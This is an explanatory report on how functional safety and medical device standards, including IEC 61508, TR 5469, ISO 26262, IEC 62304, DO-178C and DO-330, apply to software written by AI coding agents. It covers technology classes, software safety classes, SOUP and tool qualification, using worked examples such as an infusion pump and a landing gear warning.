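Suppose developers plant 20 faults in a program to estimate how many real ones their tests miss. The tests find 16 of the planted faults, or 80%, and 8 real ones. If they also found 80% of the real faults, there were 10, and two remain. This assumes that the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. Developers tend to plant typical human slips, such as a reversed comparison or a loop that stops one step early. If an agent rarely makes these slips but sometimes misunderstands a requirement, its faults may be harder to find. If the tests catch only 40%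 of them, there were 20 real faults and 12 remain. *Error guessing*, a related technique in which testers look where they expect mistakes, has the same weakness. Both techniques could regain their value if developers based them on faults collected from the particular agent they use.

In an *impact analysis*, engineers work out which modules a software change affects, then verify those modules again. An agent asked to fix one fault may also rearrange unrelated code. Comparing the two versions shows exactly which lines changed, but someone still has to work out which behaviour depends on them. One answer is to rerun every test after every change. Agents and fast computers make this practical for tests that run on a computer, but not for human review or trials on a real plant. A company can make the analysis easier by limiting which files an agent may edit for each change.

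None of the standard's tables has a row for AI that writes code. The one row that mentions AI concerns a product that uses AI to correct its own faults. Another row, "automatic software generation", seems closer. It is listed as an alternative to techniques such as formal design, and dates from a time when code generators translated a design model by fixed rules. Engineers could review the model, and the same model gave the same code each time. An agent working from written instructions provides neither a model to review nor repeatable output, so claiming this row for an agent would not show that the software has the properties the standard calls for.

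### How TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

ISO and IEC addressed AI separately in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements of its own. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design and develop safety functions, which includes coding agents.

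The report offers an example of a classification scheme with two scales. The *usage level* describes what the AI is for, from A1 to D. The *technology class* describes how well existing methods can deal with it:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
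- Class III is AI for which no known set of methods does so.

| Usage level | What the AI does | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where automated decisions are possible | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known solution |
| A2 | Works inside the system, without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known solution |
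| B1 | Used only during development; automated decision-making by the developed function is possible | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known solution |
| B2 | Used only during development; no automated decision-making by the function is possible | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known solution |
| C | Outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No known solution |
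| D | Kept apart from the safety function so that it cannot affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The "appropriate set of requirements" combines the methods of existing standards with measures that TR 5469 draws from AI research. At every level except D, the AI may learn only during development.

The table has the same entries for A1, B1 and B2. A neural network that decides when a car brakes gets the same entries as an AI tool that engineers used once, years before the product shipped. TR 5469 allows the requirements for Class II to differ between usage levels, but does not specify them for B1 or B2. Its two detailed examples, a car's camera system and a warehouse robot, are both Class II at level A1.

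### Where a coding agent falls

An agent that only writes code is at level B, because the product contains the code but not the agent. Choosing between B1 and B2 is harder because B1's definition refers to "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology", which could mean two things.

It may refer to what the finished function does. The pump controller stops the pump without human approval, so it would be B1 if an agent wrote it. A program that only displays the pressure to an operator would be B2. Nearly all automatic safety functions would then be B1, even if engineers had checked every line of code. The definitions of A1 and A2 support this reading, since they also concern decisions made in operation.

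Alternatively, it may refer to decisions that the AI makes during development. An agent whose code goes into the product unread would then be B1, and one that only suggests changes for an engineer to accept would be B2. This reading would be more useful for coding agents because it would separate them by how much control people have over the work. But the table does not set different requirements for B1 and B2, so this reading would not yet provide rules for autonomy.

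The technology class matters more, and it depends on whether engineers are classifying the agent or the code it writes. The agent runs on a large neural network, and TR 5469 considers deep learning models likely to be Class II or III. Engineers can use existing methods to review and test the C code it writes, which is how TR 5469 defines Class I.

TR 5469 partly supports focusing on the result. It discusses numerical parameters that a machine learning system produces and engineers then analyse and verify. If the engineers turn their findings into validated engineering knowledge, they can treat the resulting model as Class I. By the same reasoning, engineers could treat agent-written code like other software if they have properly analysed and verified it. This argument is reasonable, but it is only an analogy and depends entirely on the quality of the engineers' checks. It does not support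 putting code in Class I if only the agent that wrote it has looked at it.

The report also contrasts AI models with ordinary software, in which engineers generally build their intentions and knowledge into the program by a logical process. People can therefore trace through the code to find out how and why the program reached a decision. They can still trace how agent-written code reached a decision, but there may be no engineer's reasoning to explain why.

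If a company classifies the agent as Class II instead, it has to find suitable requirements in a report written mainly for machine learning inside products. Some of the properties in the report's examples carry over well. Engineers would ask whether a small change in the input to the car's camera system could change its output. For an agent, they could reword a requirement without changing its meaning and see whether the new code behaves differently. They would also ask whether the camera system is working in conditions like those in its training data, and could similarly ask whether the agent was trained on much code for the project's processor and programming language.

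Other advice is hard to apply to agent-written code. TR 5469 discusses how each row of the technique tables in IEC 61508-3 applies to AI, but it is about AI elements in the product. Under module size, it suggests limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers in a neural network, which does not help judge whether an agent has split a C function sensibly.

An agent with a fixed model seems to comply with the rule against learning in use, but some agents keep notes from earlier sessions and use them later. It is unclear whether such notes count as learning. A cautious project would treat them like other project files, keeping every version and reviewing changes.

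### The third edition

The current edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, dates from 2010, and IEC has been preparing a third. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November, and IEC still listed both as in development afterwards. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, a British industry body, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, while Analog Devices expects late 2026 or early 2027.

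The new edition adopts the technology classes of TR 5469 but calls them "software technology classes". The draft scope of Part 1, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment, covers software algorithms in Class I. It also covers those in Class II, in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover those in Class III, although hardware that runs Class III software can still have a SIL. The equivalent item in BSI's draft of Part 3 mentions all three classes but does not make clear whether Part 3 applies to Classes II and III.

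The classes could apply both to the code an agent writes and to the agent itself. Ordinary agent-written code would probably be Class I, so the usual rules would apply to it. The draft of Part 3 also covers software "used to develop a safety-related system", which seems to include the agent. If the agent is Class II, a company might have to meet TS 22440 as well. A new annex on software tools used during development, which builds on the existing tool classes T1 to T3, would also apply.

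IEC's summary of the changes to Part 1 describes clarifying the scope and referring readers to guidance elsewhere, which suggests that there will be little detail on AI. Anton Alexeev, in Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), similarly expects only some provision for non-deterministic algorithms in safety-critical applications, and implies that the topic is far from ready. Alexeev is discussing AI that runs in the product. A coding agent's output may also vary from day to day, but this variability no longer affects the product once engineers have frozen and compiled the code.

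Some of the less conspicuous changes may matter more for agents. Part 3 adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. This suits an agent that revises code many times a day. Part 1 adds more detailed requirements for people's competence and for the independence of those who carry out safety assurance. An agent has no qualifications or work history in the usual sense, so a company would presumably have to show that the engineers supervising it are competent to judge its work. That could be hard if the agent uses techniques the engineers have never used.

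TS 22440, which a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing, will go further than TR 5469 by setting requirements. Its first part covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. TR 5469 mentioned only design and development, so adding verification brings in agents that write tests or review code. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the TS 22440 draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

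The specification was further from completion than the next edition of IEC 61508, which refers to it. The comment period on a committee draft of the specification's third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The new IEC 61508 could therefore come out first and refer companies to requirements that are not yet final. A company starting a project now would have to use the 2010 edition, TR 5469 and whatever its assessor will accept.

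Another project, ISO/IEC's *Reference model on capabilities of generative AI tools for software engineering*, deals directly with AI as a software developer, though not with safety. It was at the proposal stage in March 2026. It would describe what these tools can do in software engineering processes, which might eventually give safety standards a common vocabulary for agents.

### Cars and trains

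ISO 26262 closely follows IEC 61508 in its treatment of software. Its Part 6 also has tables of techniques, and it recommends more of them, and more strongly, as the ASIL rises from A to D. Error seeding or a size limit therefore provides no more evidence about agent-written code in a car than in a chemical plant.

In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, the management consultancy Kugler Maag expects the third edition in 2027. The planned changes would adapt Part 6 to machine learning, add guidance on training data, and align the standard with ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. These changes mainly concern AI inside the car. The text of PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), discusses tools that support the development of AI, but not AI tools that write ordinary code.

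In November 2026, while the new edition was still pending, *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), an Electronic Design article contributed by the toolmaker Tasking, promoted coding agents for "certifiable" software in safety-critical automotive applications. Certification would still depend on the evidence from each project, because the present edition has no separate route for agent-written code.

The railway standard EN 50716 also has tables of techniques. One row covers artificial intelligence and machine learning in general, while the corresponding row in IEC 61508 covers only AI that corrects faults. The broader wording makes it less clear whether the row applies to a coding agent or only to AI on the train or in the signalling system. At "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1, the row makes no recommendation for or against AI.

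In April 2026, the European standards body CENELEC circulated *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment that is meant to clear up some of this. The plan was to recognise AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical, give examples, and help people interpret the AI provisions consistently for support tools and programming languages. CENELEC has limited the amendment to broadly editorial changes, so it is unlikely to set new evidence requirements for agent-written code. Publication is planned for April 2027.

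## How do medical device rules apply to agent-written software?

IEC 62304, the life-cycle standard for medical device software, mostly lists tasks and leaves the methods to the manufacturer, unlike IEC 61508, which lists techniques. The first edition, IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), prescribes no life-cycle model, team structure or document format. Assessors inspect the documentation and check that the manufacturer carried out the tasks required for the software's safety class. A manufacturer can therefore use a coding agent, as long as it completes the tasks and records.

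IEC 62304 works alongside two other standards. ISO 14971 covers risk management for the whole device. The manufacturer identifies what could hurt a patient or user, estimates the risk, and adds controls such as alarms or hardware limits. ISO 13485 covers the company's quality system, including staff competence, design reviews and suppliers. Even if a device consists entirely of software, IEC 62304 does not cover its validation, which shows that the finished device meets its users' needs.

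The law takes precedence over these standards. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated ISO 13485 since February 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA also recognises the 2006 edition of IEC 62304 with its 2015 amendment, so manufacturers can cite it in applications. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including life-cycle and risk management principles. A device that complies with a standard the EU has formally listed is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The amended IEC 62304 isn't listed, but the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, considers it the state of the art.

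### What each class requires

A manufacturer sets the software safety class by considering the worst case. Under IEC's amendment, *Medical device software* (2015), the manufacturer should assume that the software will fail, and may then take account of risk controls outside it.

Software is Class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the software is Class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury and Class C when it is death or serious injury. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

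The amendment lists which requirements apply to each class. Counting them shows where the extra work lies:

| Stage | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Software requirements | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Architecture | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Detailed design | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Writing and checking units of code | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Integration | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| System testing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
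| Release | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| **Development, total** | **23** | **48** | **54** |
| Software risk management | 1 | 11 | 11 |

The requirements for maintenance, configuration management and problem reports are the same in all classes. The development requirements grow more from class A to class B than from B to C, which adds only six. Three of these concern detailed design. The manufacturer must document a design for each unit of code and for its interfaces, and then verify it. The other three cover planning of standards, methods and tools; separation between parts of the software; and extra acceptance criteria for units.

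For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must identify the kinds of defect that its "programming technology" may introduce and show that they do not create unacceptable risk. This requirement is especially useful for agent-written code. The committee probably had programming languages in mind, but a coding agent reasonably counts too, so the manufacturer would have to find out what mistakes its agent tends to make. For every class, system test records must identify the person responsible for running the test and recording the result, so a named person would still be responsible for tests that an agent runs.

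IEC 62304 sets no target for MC/DC or any other structural coverage, even in Class C. OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents* lists the standard's requirements by title, and none of the titles mentions coverage or independent checking. Manufacturers must test or otherwise verify every software requirement, but need not measure which code the tests execute. A manufacturer using an agent would be wise to measure coverage anyway, to find branches that serve no requirement.

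### An infusion pump with two programs

Suppose an agent has written two programs for an infusion pump. The dose controller sets the motor speed so that the patient receives a drug at the rate the nurse enters. The log viewer lets service engineers read the pump's history.

The dose controller is Class C because too much of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing. The manufacturer could add a hardware limiter that caps the flow, then reconsider the class. But a limiter does not stop the controller from pumping too slowly, which could kill a patient who depends on a drug to maintain blood pressure. The controller stays in Class C unless something else outside the software, such as an independent alarm, also makes that risk acceptable.

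The log viewer is Class A if only service engineers use it. If nurses also use it to check whether a patient has had a dose, a missing entry could lead to a second dose. IEC tells manufacturers to consider harm from misleading information. The manufacturer therefore has to establish who will use the viewer before deciding how much evidence it needs.

The viewer's lower class also depends on keeping the two programs separate. If they share a processor, the viewer could fill the memory and stop the controller. IEC gives separate processors with no shared resources as an example of effective separation. An agent asked to make the viewer faster might let it read the controller's memory directly, which would undermine the case for Class A. Giving the agent access to only one program's files at a time reduces this risk, but someone should still check the interfaces after each change.

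The two programs need these records:

| Record | Dose controller (Class C) | Log viewer (Class A) |
|---|---|---|
| Development plan | Yes, including standards, methods and tools | Yes |
| Software requirements, with a check of them | Yes, including risk controls | Yes |
| Architecture and separation between parts | Yes | No |
| Detailed design of each unit and interface | Yes | No |
| Unit and integration test results | Yes | No |
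| System tests linked to requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Analysis of how the software could cause harm | Yes | Only when it changes |
| List of SOUP | Yes, with its requirements and known faults | Yes |
| Known faults at release | Listed and evaluated | Listed |
| Record of how the release was made | Yes | No |
| Maintenance, change and problem records | Yes | Yes |

The manufacturer would need these same records if people had written both programs. Nobody has to read the log viewer's code, as at Level D in aviation. For the controller, the manufacturer should add the model version, instructions and session logs to its record of how it made the release, because they would help engineers investigate a fault later.

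### Is agent-written code SOUP?

IEC 62304 has special rules for *SOUP*, software of unknown provenance. The term covers generally available software that was not developed for the device, such as an operating system. It also covers existing software that lacks adequate records of how it was developed.

The argument for treating agent-written code as software of unknown provenance (SOUP) is that nobody can account for its design. The engineers who requested the code did not choose its structure, and the company that trained the model cannot explain the choice. The agent may also have reproduced open-source code without identifying its source.

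If the code is SOUP, the manufacturer must identify it and, in Classes B and C, specify what it must do and what hardware and software it needs. The manufacturer must also evaluate published lists of its known faults, but new code has no such list. These rules suit products with other users and a fault history, like the commercial software that DO-395 will cover in aviation. The manufacturer normally doesn't have to document the internal design of SOUP, so calling the dose controller SOUP would reduce the evidence for the most dangerous part of the pump. In 2015, IEC ruled out treating a complete medical device software system as SOUP.

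The opposing argument is that the manufacturer controls the development. It writes the requirements, chooses the agent, and can save every version and reject any of them. The code is made for the device and is not generally available. On this view, the ordinary requirements apply in full, including detailed design for Class C.

This second argument is stronger for code an agent writes within a managed project. If such code counted as SOUP, a manufacturer could delete its session logs and claim the lighter rules because it had no records. A prototype that a doctor made with an agent last year, with no requirements or development history, fits the definition of SOUP much better. Any libraries the agent adds are SOUP in either case, so the manufacturer should compare its SOUP list with what the finished program contains.

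### The second edition

The second edition of IEC 62304, which would replace the three classes with two levels, is further away than Critical Software's forecast of 2027. IEC's project record, *Health software*, still lists it at the committee-draft stage. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and would issue a second committee draft. The institute does not expect a final draft before 2028, and publication may slip to 2029.

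Under the proposal IntuitionLabs describes, software would qualify for the lower level only if it could not contribute to a hazardous situation. Software that implements a risk control would go in the upper level. The infusion pump's manufacturer could no longer put the dose controller in the lowest grade by surrounding it with hardware protection. According to slides published by Qualio, a software vendor, even lower-level software would need some architectural planning, so the log viewer would need slightly more documentation than it does now.

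In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, one of the experts drafting the edition, describes another change. Manufacturers would have to control whatever they need to recreate the software, such as source code, compilers or test tools, and would decide for themselves what that includes. Saved source code and a compiler are enough to rebuild an agent-written program, so manufacturers need the agent itself only if they treat their instructions to it as the master copy and generate new code for each release.

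The new edition probably won't settle how to treat coding agents. BSI's *Medical device software* gives a draft scope that includes health software containing AI but excludes the validation of software tools used to design devices. Kaestner says the drafters deliberately kept AI a small part of the standard. According to IntuitionLabs, the July 2026 working draft puts AI in an annex with no new mandatory requirements.

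### What the FDA sees

An FDA reviewer mostly sees documents. FDA guidance from 2023 sets two levels of documentation for applications, Basic and Enhanced. The infusion pump would need Enhanced documentation because a software failure could kill someone. The manufacturer assesses this risk before taking risk controls into account, so a hardware limiter might lower the controller's class under IEC 62304 but would not reduce the documentation the FDA expects. The application would include the risk management file, requirements, architecture, detailed design, test procedures and results, and known faults, but the guidance does not ask for source code.

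Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) goes further and claims that the FDA never receives the code. It would be safer to say that the FDA seldom does, since in 2010 it invited infusion pump makers to submit their code for its experts to analyze before formal review. Still, a reviewer normally can't directly check whether a design document matches the program, and an agent can easily write a convincing document that doesn't match it.

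The agent is also a tool that the manufacturer uses, so rules on the software manufacturers use may also apply to it. The FDA's Computer Software Assurance guidance, finalised in September 2025, covers software used in production or the quality system, but not software in the device. Under the guidance, a manufacturer identifies what it will use the software for, considers whether a failure could compromise safety, and chooses checks in proportion to the risk. ISO 13485 requires companies to validate quality system software before first use and, as appropriate, after changes.

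These rules seem to cover an agent that maintains trace links or test records. It is less clear whether they cover an agent that only writes device code, because the manufacturer must verify that code anyway. If engineers review and test everything the agent produces, light checks on the agent may be enough. If the agent's report replaces an engineer's review of the dose controller, the manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that the agent is reliable, of the kind other industries gather through tool qualification. The manufacturer should also repeat its checks on the agent when the supplier updates the model.

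The FDA has also published papers on generative AI, including one for its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. These papers cover generative models inside devices, not ordinary device code that an agent wrote.

IntuitionLabs cites a 2025 review by Chen and colleagues in which design or software process faults accounted for 50% of recalls of AI-enabled devices, compared with 22% for all devices cleared through the same FDA route. The review covers AI inside devices, so it does not show how reliable agent-written code is.

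Innolitics supports its case for devices with agent-written software with a dozen FDA clearances, but it does not identify any of the devices as having such software. The clearances are precedents for other changes in software development, such as agile methods, command-line programs and a rewrite in Python. They show that the FDA can accept new ways of working, but not that it has knowingly accepted agent-written code. Some cleared devices may already contain agent-written code, since a public clearance summary need not mention how the manufacturer wrote its software.

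### Can the evidence come after the code?

Innolitics, which sells regulatory services and offers guaranteed clearance, argues that no code is compliant in itself, whoever wrote it, because compliance depends on the evidence about the code. Its advice to a company with a working AI-generated prototype is therefore "wrap, don't rewrite", meaning keep the code and build the evidence around it.

Its hypothetical example is a program that cardiologists made with AI to detect early heart failure from wearable heart monitors. The program works on their test data, but it has no documentation or error handling and uses unverified libraries. The consultants first write down what the program must do and analyse the hazards. They then keep the original core logic and build a wrapper around it that rejects bad input, handles crashes and checks that results fall within an expected range. Finally, they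 deal with the libraries, test the whole system and link each requirement to a risk control and a passing test.

A wrapper like this catches crashes and absurd results, but it can miss plausible mistakes. If a nurse sets the infusion pump to 5 ml an hour and the controller delivers 8, both are ordinary rates, so a range check would miss the error. Catching it would require an independent measurement of the flow or a second calculation of the correct motor speed.

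StarFish Medical, which develops devices for other companies, takes a stricter view in *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It*. It tells developers to discard AI-generated code they do not understand, even if it works, because they could not maintain it and it might do things they had not noticed. In one case, a developer asked an AI only to add comments to some code, but it also reactivated an old variable, which set the result of a calculation to zero.

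StarFish's concern about maintenance points to a deeper problem: nobody may be able to recover the reasons for a design. Suppose the dose controller averages the last four flow readings. An engineer documenting it afterwards can see the four, but not whether the agent chose it to detect blockages quickly or copied it from an unrelated program. A later engineer might change it to sixteen to smooth out noise, and so delay the blockage alarm. A human author might remember the reason, but Innolitics itself notes that agents start each session without remembering the last, so an agent asked later would have to infer a reason from the code and any saved logs.

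Innolitics could fairly reply that whether four is safe matters more than why the agent chose it. Engineers can work out how many readings the alarm can tolerate, test that number, and record their reasoning, which may be better than any the agent had. But they can only do this for choices they notice, and a long program contains many that look unimportant. For new work, Innolitics also recommends writing the specification first and reviewing every change before accepting it, which would avoid much of the problem.

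The rules do not forbid starting from a prototype. IEC 62304 does not fix the order of work, and the FDA has long excluded feasibility studies from its design controls. IEC 62304 also has a precedent for adding evidence later, in its rules for legacy software, which let a manufacturer identify missing records and create those that would reduce risk, with system test records as the minimum. But this route is only for software that is already legally on the market, and the manufacturer must also review reports of incidents in use, which do not exist for a new prototype. According to Kaestner, some manufacturers have used the legacy rules "to cheat", and the drafters of the second edition plan to move them to an annex that contains only guidance.

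The wrapping approach works better or worse depending on the safety class. For the log viewer, the manufacturer can write the requirements and system tests after the code and still have all the evidence Class A requires. For the dose controller, the manufacturer needs a design detailed enough for someone to implement each unit correctly. As with low-level requirements in aviation, a design copied from finished code is not evidence that the code is right. The manufacturer could test the design by asking an engineer who has not seen the code to check the design against the requirements and write the unit from it. For a short program like the dose controller, this amounts to a rewrite, which removes most of the reason for keeping the prototype's code.

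## Must a coding agent be qualified as a tool?

A company does not have to qualify a coding agent if it fully checks the agent's output. DO-178C requires qualification when a project uses a tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and does not verify the tool's output as the standard specifies. Umer describes the condition as relying on a tool's output without full manual verification. The usual precedent is the compiler. Most aviation projects use an unqualified one and test its output.

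Suppose an agent writes the line of C for the landing gear warning. If a reviewer compares the line with its low-level requirement and testers run the compiled program, the project has skipped no required step and does not need to qualify the agent. If the project drops the review because the agent rarely gets such lines wrong, it is relying on the agent to meet an objective and must qualify the agent. Level D does not require code review, so a project at that level can leave the agent's code unread without qualifying the agent.

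Full checking is slow, though. If an agent writes 10,000 lines in an afternoon and a reviewer checks 150 lines an hour, the review takes about 67 hours. The faster agents write, the more reviewer time a company would save by letting a tool do some of the checking, but that tool may then need qualification.

### Three ways to classify a tool

In aviation, DO-178C determines how strictly a project must qualify a tool, and DO-330, RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011), describes the evidence. EASA recognises it along with its European twin, ED-215. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from TQL-5 to TQL-1, the strictest, and depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

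| Software level | Criterion 1: output becomes part of the flight software | Criterion 2: checks the software, and the project uses the result to skip other work too | Criterion 3: checks the software, and replaces only that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The first column is much stricter because a tool that writes code can put a fault into the aircraft, while a tool that checks code can only miss an existing one. At TQL-1, the toolmaker has to develop the tool about as rigorously as Level A flight software. At TQL-5, the user states what the tool must do for the project and shows that it does, without needing to know how it works inside. That helps when the tool is a language model, because its users seldom know how the supplier trained it.

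The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts tools by their possible effect on the finished program. EL-Sayed gives examples of each class:

| Class | Possible effect | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Output does not contribute to the program, even indirectly | Text editor, requirements tool that generates no code | Reasons for choosing the tool |
| T2 | Can miss a fault but cannot directly create one | Static analyser, coverage tool, test harness generator | Also a clear description of the tool's behaviour, and an assessment of how it could fail |
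| T3 | Output contributes to the program | Optimising compiler | Also evidence that the tool conforms to its description |

If a company lacks the conformance evidence for a T3 tool, it needs effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults might cause. This allows the use of an unqualified agent, much as DO-178C does. EL-Sayed complains that the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not vary with the SIL, so a compiler for a SIL 1 pump falls under the same clause as one for a SIL 4 reactor trip.

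ISO 26262 considers the tool and the checks around it together. *Tool impact* (TI) is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the safety-related product or fail to detect one. *Tool error detection* (TD) is how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that malfunction. They combine to give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1: very likely caught | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: everything else |
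|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no safety effect possible | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: safety effect possible | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 requires no qualification. Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence and TCL3 as a low one. Validas, a German company that qualifies tools, warns that TCL1 means the team should not trust the tool and must check everything it produces. The two descriptions are consistent if the confidence is in the tool and its checks together. Validas adds that TCL1 can cost more than qualification when the checks are manual code reviews, as they are for the agent.

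The method for qualifying a TCL2 or TCL3 tool depends on both the TCL and the ASIL, as the chipmaker Renesas explains. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL A or B, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends relying on a record of successful use or evaluating the toolmaker's development process. At ASIL C or D, it most strongly recommends validating the tool by testing or using one developed to a safety standard.

### Four uses of an agent

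The classification depends on what the agent does, so one agent can have several classifications. The table assumes that the company relies on the agent's output without the usual check.

| Use | DO-178C | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | TQL-1 at Level A, TQL-2 at B, TQL-3 at C | T3 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on what later tests would catch |
| Writing tests | TQL-5 | T2 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on what other tests would catch |
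| Reviewing code | TQL-5, or TQL-4 at Levels A and B if a clean review also justifies dropping some tests | T2 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on what later tests would catch |
| Judging test results | TQL-5 | T2 | Usually TCL3, because few checks follow |

For flight controls, an agent that writes unreviewed code would need the strictest tool qualification in aviation, while one that decides whether the same code passed its tests would need the lightest. The lightest qualification is reasonable for a conventional comparison program, which can only miss a fault. It is less reasonable for an agent that the project also uses for the other jobs in the table, because a single misunderstanding can then affect several checks.

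The classification also depends on the agent's permissions. A review agent that only reports a missing bracket is a checking tool. If it can also insert the bracket, its output becomes part of the program, which moves it to T3 and to aviation's strictest column. The same classification applies to an agent that writes tests and adjusts the code until they pass. A company that wants the lighter classification should give the agent read-only access to the source code and keep a record of that setting.

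Agents often write small programs as they work, for example to compare test results with a file of expected values. DO-330 defines a tool as a computer program, or a functional part of one, used to help develop, transform, test or analyse other software. The comparison program fits this definition, and if the project relies on its results, it needs qualification too. An agent that writes a new one every session creates another unqualified tool. It would be better for engineers to approve one comparison program that the agent cannot change.

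IEC 61508 is weak on requirements. EL-Sayed lists a requirements tool without code generation as T1, and notes that T1 tools need no qualification even when their errors affect safety. That example suits a program that stores and numbers requirements. An agent that writes "locked" where the system engineers wrote "down and locked" contributes at least indirectly to the executable code, so it arguably belongs in T3. A company could cite the example to claim T1, but an assessor would have good grounds to object.

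The third edition of IEC 61508 should deal with some of these complaints. In the draft scheme that EL-Sayed presented in 2024, the evidence depends on the tool's effect, the safety impact, and how well the user can detect its errors. The result is a grade from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. For a tool that generates code, the grades are:

| Safety impact (apparently matching the SIL) | Errors caught on the tool's direct input or output | Errors caught only on something derived from it | Neither |
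|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

For an agent, the first of the detection columns would presumably mean reviewing or analysing the source code, and the second testing the compiled program. At the highest impact, a team that only tests the program would need grade 3, and a team that also checks the code would need grade 1. At grade 1, the draft highly recommends only a usage plan and user documentation, which a company could plausibly write for an agent. At grade 4, the draft strongly favours evidence of the tool's module design and of module tests with coverage. It is unclear what that would mean for a neural network, which has no modules that engineers designed for particular parts of the job. The published edition may differ from this draft.

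### How code generators and compilers earned trust

In SCADE, a development environment made by Ansys, engineers draw control software as diagrams, and a code generator called KCG translates the diagrams into C. Aircraft makers have long used KCG for Level A software. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022) describes the approach for cars.

KCG's input language has a precise mathematical definition, so each valid diagram has one meaning. Because KCG translates each construct by a fixed rule, its developers can specify the correct C and test for it. They developed KCG to roughly the standard of the software it produces, and users work with one frozen version within documented limits. When KCG is qualified, an aircraft project can treat the diagram as its low-level requirements and skip reviewing the C against it. The project still has to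 check the diagram against the high-level requirements, because KCG will reproduce any mistake in the diagram, such as a landing gear warning that uses the wrong meaning of "locked".

Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria developed CompCert, a C compiler, and proved that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. They specified the meaning of C programs and of the resulting assembly code, and a computer checked each step of the proof. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers on millions of random programs and found more than 300 new bugs. The faults they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen later used CompCert for the controllers of emergency diesel generators in nuclear plants, but still had to qualify it, because even a proven compiler needs instructions for use and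 evidence that it works as installed.

Most compilers have no such proof. For these, Sightsys, which sells compiler test suites from Solid Sands, recommends aiming for a "known-defect" compiler, since a compiler with no defects is practically unachievable. Engineers run the test suite with the same settings and target processor as the project, list the failures, and avoid or work around the constructs that trigger them. The result holds only for that configuration, so changing the compiler version, an optimisation setting or the processor can invalidate it.

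### What a language model lacks

The survey *ESBMC* (2026) describes a tool that searches programs for faults by mathematical analysis. It lists what the tool would need for qualification under DO-330: operational requirements that define its intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Most of these would be hard to provide for a coding agent, though some of the problems can be fixed.

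Changes in the model version are the easiest problem to fix. Suppliers often replace their models, sometimes within months, while an aircraft program lasts for decades. A company can store a copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to download, and run it on its own computers. With a closed model, it needs a contract that keeps one version available. In either case, it also has to freeze the agent's instructions, its tools and the software that connects them, since a change to any of these can change the code the agent writes.

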